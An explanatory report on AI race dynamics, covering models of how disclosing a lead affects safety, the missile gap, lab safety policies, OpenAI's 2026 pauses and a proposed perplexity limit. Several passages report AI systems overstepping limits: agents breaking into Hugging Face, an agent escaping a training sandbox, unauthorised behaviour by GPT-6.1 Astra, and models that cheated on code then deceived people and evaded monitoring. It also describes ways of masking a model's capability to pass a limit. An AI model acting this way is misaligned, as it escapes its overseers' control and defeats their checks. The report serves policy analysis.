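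When capabilities are secret, only weak teams cut corners. The winner is therefore reckless only if both teams are weak, which becomes much less likely as µ grows. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader cuts corners if the follower is close behind. Near-ties remain fairly common, and adding teams makes them more common. With enmity and µ both at 1 and all capabilities public, the chance of disaster rises from 67 percent for two teams to 75 percent for three.

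The result depends on several assumptions. In the model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, so a tiny advantage matters a lot. Teams choose their level of safety once and can't make agreements or respond when a rival neglects safety. Teams that can't see one another's capabilities still know the true range of possible capabilities, so they never systematically overestimate a rival. This last assumption makes secrecy look safer than it would be among companies that rely on rumours and boasts.

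### How much a small lead decides

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, and luck also plays a part:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 in performance wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20.

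Disclosure leads states to compete less if they find they are far apart, but to drop precautions to get ahead if they find they are close. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, disclosure lowers the risk when m is below about 6 and raises it above that. When m is close to 0, precautions barely reduce a state's chance of winning, so both states take all of them whatever they know. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure is best early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer near the end.

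The base model counts only the winner's precautions. AI companies that are behind also train and test models, so an extension in which the loser can also cause a disaster is more realistic. In that extension, the race is more dangerous because each state benefits less from its own caution and so takes fewer precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly revealed a close race, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have chosen not to compete. The Americans wrongly thought they were behind in long-range missiles and raced to catch up. The cases fit the model, but they aren't independent tests of it. Sputnik, the example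 of a dangerous disclosure, also helped persuade Americans that they were behind in missiles.

The value of m for AI is unknown. Anthropic and OpenAI traded the top position on the ECI during 2026 and both stayed in the race, which suggests that a small lead has not been decisive so far. If AI starts to speed up AI development much more for the leader than for its rivals, a lead of a few weeks could decide the race. Publishing exact positions would then be more dangerous, and public interest in them would be at its highest.

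### Sharing knowledge with a follower

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Both states always know each other's position, so the model can't be used to compare keeping the lead secret with disclosing it. It does show what happens when states share what they know about the technology itself.

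Sharing safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one simulation, the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Two equally advanced states choose this version as long as the chance for the most capable version is above about 20 percent. If research lowers that chance to 16 percent, both states switch to the most capable version, and the risk of each deployment rises from 5 to 16 percent. Sharing therefore increases the danger when a small improvement leads states to switch. It reduces the danger when the improvement is large or when the states already use the most capable version.

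Helping a follower catch up can also work either way. The outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the technology the follower already has:

- If the product is high, the follower deploys its technology at once, before it understands the risks. Catching up makes the race safer because the follower can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.
- If the product is moderate, the follower waits until it has caught up and then deploys, so catching up makes the race more dangerous.
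- If the product is very low, neither state deploys anything until it is fully safe.

Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for certain ranges of the other quantities in their model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead always reduces safety. The models differ because Stafford and colleagues assume that a state learns to use a technology more safely as it advances. If that is true of AI, a company that is far behind and desperate may be more dangerous than one that is level with its rivals.

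*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that being behind makes people reckless. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more in the short term, but it added to the participant's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The study found that fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early momentum all contributed to unsafe choices, so attitudes to risk alone did not explain them. However, participants endangered only themselves, so the experiment is a poor guide to how people treat a disaster that would affect everyone.

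### Seeing that a rival has stopped

A company could also disclose whether it is still developing more capable models. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. In this model, a firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The chance of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped.

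If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how long they will race. Suppose they reach a point where, even if its rival had stopped, another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2 percent but carry a 3 percent chance of disaster. A firm whose rival had stopped would stop there too. The rival knows this, so it can safely stop first. Both firms therefore stop no later than that point.

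Delays in learning that a rival has stopped weaken this reasoning. If the delays are very long, both firms may keep racing until there is a disaster, because neither expects the other to respond in time. If they are short enough, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second. Under certain conditions on profits, they overshoot the limit by at most an amount proportional to the average delay.

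Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm fears its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, they race to disaster. If it is high, two rational firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news about the rival can make matters worse, because a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first. Only much faster news makes an early stop stable again.

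Benchmark scores would be a poor way to show how far ahead a developer is, because its internal models can improve quickly while its public ones hardly change, as happened at Anthropic in early 2026.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik. American intelligence then greatly overestimated how many of these missiles the Soviet Union would have, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) and the documents in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

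| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force expected around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number | 4 launchers |

The 1960 estimate was therefore 35 to 50 times too high. The United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959, and Bird and Bird think it may have been ahead from that year. It had about 40 missiles by 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

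Analysts knew a lot about Soviet missile tests but almost nothing about production or deployment. They had photographs of only part of the country, so they did not treat the lack of visible launch sites as evidence that there were none. By early 1960 they had concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme, but they still expected a large, steady build-up, because the country seemed capable of one and the missiles seemed so valuable to its strategy. The first Soviet ICBM was clumsy, needed enormous support facilities and could not stay fuelled for long, and the Soviet leaders chose to wait for better ones, even as their premier, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to be mass-producing missiles.

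Institutional interests also affected the estimates. The US Air Force, which would receive more money if the threat was large, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest. A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan in Bird and Bird's collection traces the figure of 500 to an earlier forecast of Soviet bombers. When that forecast proved wrong, Air Force analysts applied the same number to missiles.

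Better evidence came in August 1960, when the first successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes had. As coverage grew in 1961, suspected launch sites turned out to be something else or barely under construction. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, also told the CIA that Khrushchev was bluffing. The September estimate largely settled the question, although Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission in late 1961.

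### What the error did to the race

The scare led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1965 it had more than 1,000 ICBMs. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing its real strength, but most of the American build-up came after the satellites had already revealed it. In his *Draft Memorandum* to President Kennedy, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave other reasons for wanting a large force, including striking Soviet military targets if deterrence failed and protecting American allies. Overestimating Soviet strength helped start the build-up but can't explain all of it.

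The race to build the atomic bomb followed a similar course. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, and Albert Einstein later said he would not have supported it if he had known the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it became clear that Germany would lose, so correcting an overestimate does not necessarily stop the race it started.

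In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a mistake could reduce safety. A leader with a true lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 keeps its safety level at 0.4 if both sides know the lead. If the leader wrongly thinks it is 0.2 behind, it cuts its safety level to 0.2, the lowest at which winning is worth as much to it as letting the rival win. The chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent, although the leader would have won without the extra risk.

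Uncertainty can have the same effect without any bias. McNamara (1967), in the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, said that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case". An AI company that follows this rule and thinks a rival could be from three months behind to three months ahead will act as if the rival is three months ahead. Narrowing the range would reduce the pressure to hurry even if the central estimate stayed the same.

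Revealing the real gap had dangers too. A newspaper columnist reported the new, lower estimate four days after it was completed, so the Soviet leaders soon knew that their bluff had failed. A year later they were placing missiles in Cuba. *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962* lists 156 American ICBMs against 44 Soviet ones and calculates that the Cuban deployment would have doubled the Soviet missile force. The deployment looks like the gamble that Stafford and colleagues expect from a capable follower, but the timing doesn't prove that revealing the gap caused it.

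For AI companies, the case is a warning about estimates that rest on boasts, missing evidence and the judgement of people who benefit when a threat looks large. It does not show that AI companies make errors of similar size. Rivals can test one another's released models within hours, whereas nobody outside the Soviet Union could inspect its missile force. The comparison is closer for unreleased models, where outsiders have no equivalent of Corona. The missile gap also led to the building of more existing weapons, so it provides little evidence on whether engineers take fewer precautions when they think a rival is ahead. It also does not show what happens when a company underestimates a rival, as the Americans had done with Soviet satellites. President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority until Sputnik came as a shock.

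### Who should know the lead

For the companies themselves, whether knowing the lead makes a race safer depends mainly on how close they are and how much a small lead matters. If one company is far ahead, telling its rivals is fairly safe in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, because they have less reason to race. But in Stafford and colleagues' model, a desperate follower may gamble if its technology is already good enough. If Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level and a few weeks could be decisive, sharing exact scores for their internal models would push both to cut corners. Fast, checkable evidence that a rival has stopped is safer to share, and current proposals to slow down would need it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such evidence helps most when trust is already high, and slow or partial evidence can do harm when trust is only moderate.

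A government acting as a referee can benefit from knowing the lead. It could tell a company that its fears about a rival are exaggerated without publishing either company's results. It could also help arrange a pact like the one in *The IAEA Solution*, in which a follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, such a pact works only for some sizes of gap, so arranging one requires knowing the gap. However, none of the models includes a referee. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, governments are the racers, and an American government that learned China was close behind might press its own companies to hurry.

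The models do not include the public either, and anything the public knows, rivals know too. Publishing the lead therefore has all the risks of telling competitors. The main argument for publishing it anyway is democratic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes proper public debate about the dangers harder. During the missile gap controversy, the CIA did not publish its estimates, but politicians and journalists used the conclusions, and voters heard about the threat without seeing how weak the evidence was.

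Companies could give the public much of what it needs for that debate, such as what their models can do and what precautions they take, without publishing a precise ranking of their unreleased models. The case for also publishing the ranking is strongest while a small lead makes little difference, or when people are racing against a rival who is much further behind than they think.

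## How companies and pacing proposals rely on estimates of the lead

AI developers have made safety promises that depend on how they compare with their rivals. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-minded project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

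To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to forecast when a rival will succeed and be confident that the rival will get there first. Suppose luck could move each company's date of success by about four months in either direction (one standard deviation). A rival with a two-month lead would then finish first 64 percent of the time, and a rival with a twelve-month lead would do so 98 percent of the time. Public indicators can usually detect a one-year lead, but they can't reliably detect a two-month lead. No benchmark index measures the chance of reaching AGI within two years, so that part of the judgement has to come from forecasts.

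It is also unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by this promise. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the company kept the charter, including the promise, when it restructured. But index.vn reports that OpenAI's newer principles, from April 2026, don't mention stepping aside for another project.

### Conditions about rivals in safety policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) is its policy on models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, regardless of which developer is ahead.

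Another part of the policy does depend on rivals. When it announced the new version, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

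To apply this clause, OpenAI needs to know whether a rival's released model has a particular dangerous ability, not the length of a lead in months. Outsiders can test for such an ability. British and American government testers, for example, published an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after Moonshot announced the model. It is harder to judge whether two companies' safeguards are comparable. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the clause may also change.

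Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. On the ECI, Anthropic took first place in June, shared it with OpenAI in October and held it alone again in November, so whether it meets the first condition could change within weeks. Anthropic's leaders also do not know OpenAI's unreleased models. When the two companies are close, Anthropic's leaders could honestly say they were unsure whether it was ahead, and outsiders could not prove them wrong.

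### Spending a lead

A developer that is four months ahead can stop for up to four months and still be first, provided the estimate is right and its nearest rival continues at the same speed. Safety researchers call this spending the lead. If the estimate is uncertain, the developer can safely spend much less. Suppose its best estimate is four months, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is two months:

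| Length of pause | Chance of losing first place |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% |
| 2 months | 16% |
| 3 months | 31% |
| 4 months | 50% |

A company willing to accept a 10 percent chance of losing first place could pause for about six weeks. If the estimate's standard deviation were one month instead of two, it could pause for almost twelve weeks. Better measurement would therefore nearly double the time available for safety work without changing the lead. An error of two months is realistic for public estimates, since the choice of index alone changed Kimi K3's measured lag by about three months.

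How long a company can delay its work without falling behind depends on its lead over the nearest company that will not slow down. If Anthropic is six months ahead of Moonshot but two weeks ahead of OpenAI, it can delay by only two weeks on its own. If OpenAI and Google stop too, it can delay by up to six months.

A company can also use up its lead gradually. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20 percent to its compute costs. If that leaves five sixths of the compute for research, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate implies, OpenAI's research would slow by about 9 percent. Over a year, it would lose roughly one month of progress, a change too small for any public index to detect.

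### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI has stopped some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: the company's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

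OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. An AI agent had escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

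| | Days | ECI points at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|
| August pause | 14 | 0.5 |
| September pause | 11 | 0.4 |
| Both | 25 | 1.0 |

These figures assume that all progress stopped, so the actual delay was probably shorter. A full 25-day delay would be about a seventh of OpenAI's six-month lead over Moonshot at GPT-5.5 Pro's level, but more than half of its 47-day lead over Anthropic at that level, as measured by release dates.

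OpenAI had no lead on public scores when it announced the first pause, because in mid-August it was 0.8 points behind Anthropic. It may have been ahead internally, since Astra already existed. By late October it was level with Anthropic on the ECI, so the pauses did not make it fall behind. An outsider could not have measured the pauses' effect, because a one-point difference is well within the uncertainty of each company's score.

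OpenAI also delayed a release in September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Holding back a finished model costs the company revenue and makes it look further behind, but doesn't reduce its internal lead if research continues.

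### How much lead the plans assume

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has sorted plans for keeping advanced AI under human control according to how much time each plan leaves for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The American government, which makes lead time a top priority | One to three years |
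| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small group of staff at the leading company | Very little |

Plan C depends most on measuring the lead, because a company with a nine-month lead can attempt safety research that would be pointless to start with a two-month lead. Public indicators put the best American companies roughly three to six months ahead of Moonshot, which is within the plan's range. The same indicators put Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks of each other, so neither could follow Plan C alone unless its internal lead were much longer than its public one.

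Plan B requires a longer lead than any recent estimate, so the government would have to extend the lead. Anthropic forecasts an American lead of 12 to 24 months under tighter export controls, which is within the range Plan B requires. The government would also need to know whether its measures were lengthening the lead, but the backward-looking gap would show this only after a delay. Plan A requires the least precise estimate of the lead because the followers slow down too, but each country still needs evidence that the others are complying.

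Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written about slowing down, in a series of essays called *We must pace the frontier*. If Lifland's response to the second part is right and the slowdown has to last many years, even the longest measured lead is too short, and the leading companies would need an agreement that includes the companies behind them. A lead of six months rather than four would then mainly give them more time to negotiate it.

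Larsen, Lifland and Westover compare several ways to slow down. A company that moves computing power away from capabilities research still has the chips, and one that delays the use of finished models still has the models. If companies instead stop training base models above a certain level of ability, Larsen and colleagues expect them to keep discovering better algorithms that they are not yet allowed to use at the frontier. All of these unused resources can speed up progress later, so if the limit ended or a company broke it, that company could return quickly to something close to its old trend. Two companies with equal scores during a slowdown could therefore be far apart soon after it ended.

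### The proposal to limit perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As Constantin describes the plan, the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules have to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

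Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, the formulas are

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability the model gave to each actual token)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens in a text. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that appear, so its perplexity is lower. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as pretraining loss.

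Pachocki (2026) had argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's own results. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

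A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training compute, because better algorithms let companies build stronger models with the same compute. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and a compute limit of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed them.

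Converting perplexity into months is difficult because its rate of improvement has changed so much. Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham, estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A difference of 0.01 therefore equals about five and a half months of progress at the old rate but only about 23 days at the new one. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

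A shared limit would also change the lead. Suppose one company reaches it on 1 March and a rival four months behind reaches it on 1 July. If the limit is still in force in July, the two companies have equally good base models and the first has lost its lead in pretraining, though it may have better algorithms ready to use. If the limit rises on 1 May, the first company has lost only two months. A company deciding whether to sign would want to know its lead to within a month or so and how long each limit would last. Public indicators can't measure the lead that precisely, and Altman and Brockman have not set the first limit.

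### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. An article on Sina Finance, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), reports these figures from Kaplan's reply, with capability measured on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI:

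| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, more than a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate, but their losses are almost the same. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Anthropic's score similarly rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the loss hardly changed.

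Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to change what companies do. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of the argument in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, companies would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and avoid monitoring. Kaplan wants limits to also account for a model's abilities after all its training and its tendency to evade monitoring.

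Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would leave. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted this relationship:

ECI score = constant + a × log-perplexity of the base model + b × release date

The coefficient b, which measures how fast scores rise when perplexity stays the same, was 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Better reinforcement learning and other later training could therefore keep progress going at about half the rate (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into the later stages.

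If it did apply, it would affect how long a lead lasted over a company outside the agreement. In November, Anthropic was 12 ECI points ahead of Moonshot. If a limit slowed Anthropic to 6.9 points a year and Moonshot continued at 13.3, Moonshot would catch up in a little under two years. If Anthropic stopped completely, Moonshot would catch up in less than eleven months. These estimates assume that Moonshot's speed does not depend on Anthropic's progress. If it does, Moonshot could take longer to catch up.

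The evidence supports Kaplan's claim that loss alone is a poor measure of capability, but it does not support the conclusion that a limit would be useless. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the proposal, because even a partial slowdown helps and companies could add further limits later.

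### Whether a shared measure would reveal the lead

OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures do not yet show which company is ahead. OpenAI tested on text from its own codebase, and Mowshowitz points out that scores also depend on the training data and on how each company divides text into tokens. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the shape of the company's loss curve could be a measurement artefact.

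A common test set would solve part of this problem. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make one fairly easily. Ivanov's results suggest that the choice of text matters less than it might seem, since open-weight models' perplexities on code, web pages and other material correlated strongly. Companies that published dated results on the same text would reveal their lead in pretraining, including any lead from unreleased models, which outsiders cannot learn from release dates.

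Loss alone would still not reveal the whole lead. By that measure, GPT-4o was level with o3, and GPT-4.5 was ahead of both. A company with the same loss as a rival could be more than a year ahead because of better reinforcement learning. Loss would be most useful alongside capability scores for the same internal models, which would give competitors an even clearer picture.

An outsider can judge whether a company is slowing down without comparing it with other companies. Mowshowitz accepts that loss figures may not be comparable between companies at first, and cares more about how each company's models improve over time. If OpenAI's log-perplexity went back to falling by 0.022 a year, that would be good evidence of slower pretraining, even if OpenAI measured it on a private test set. The figures would have to cover internal models, since a company could otherwise appear to slow down by releasing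 less.

### Who could check the numbers

Anyone with enough hardware can measure the perplexity of an open-weight base model, as Ivanov did. Outsiders can't do this for Claude or GPT because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release their base models or the probabilities needed. Outsiders could therefore use public files to check much of Moonshot's compliance with an agreement, but they would need access to Anthropic or OpenAI to check theirs.

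The checker would need to do more than run a test, because a company can make a capable model look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. A company could get under a limit less obviously by training its model to give a probability of one in a million to a token that makes up 1 percent of the text. Each appearance of the token would add 13.8 to the sum, and together they would raise the average log-perplexity by about 0.14. A model with a true log-perplexity of 0.76 would then score about 0.90, the same as GPT-4o.

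Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to reveal any hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues warn that some cases would be unclear, such as when a company changes how it divides text into tokens or trains its models to predict several tokens at once. Neither Pachocki nor Altman and Brockman have said who would decide whether such a change broke the rules.

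METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside group can examine confidential measurements without publishing them. An auditor with similar access could keep the exact losses secret and announce only whether each company was within the limit. The timing of the announcements could still reveal a company's lead. If the auditor said in March that one company had reached the limit and in July that a second had, everyone would learn that the first had been about four months ahead in pretraining. The auditor could avoid this by announcing only that no company had crossed the limit.
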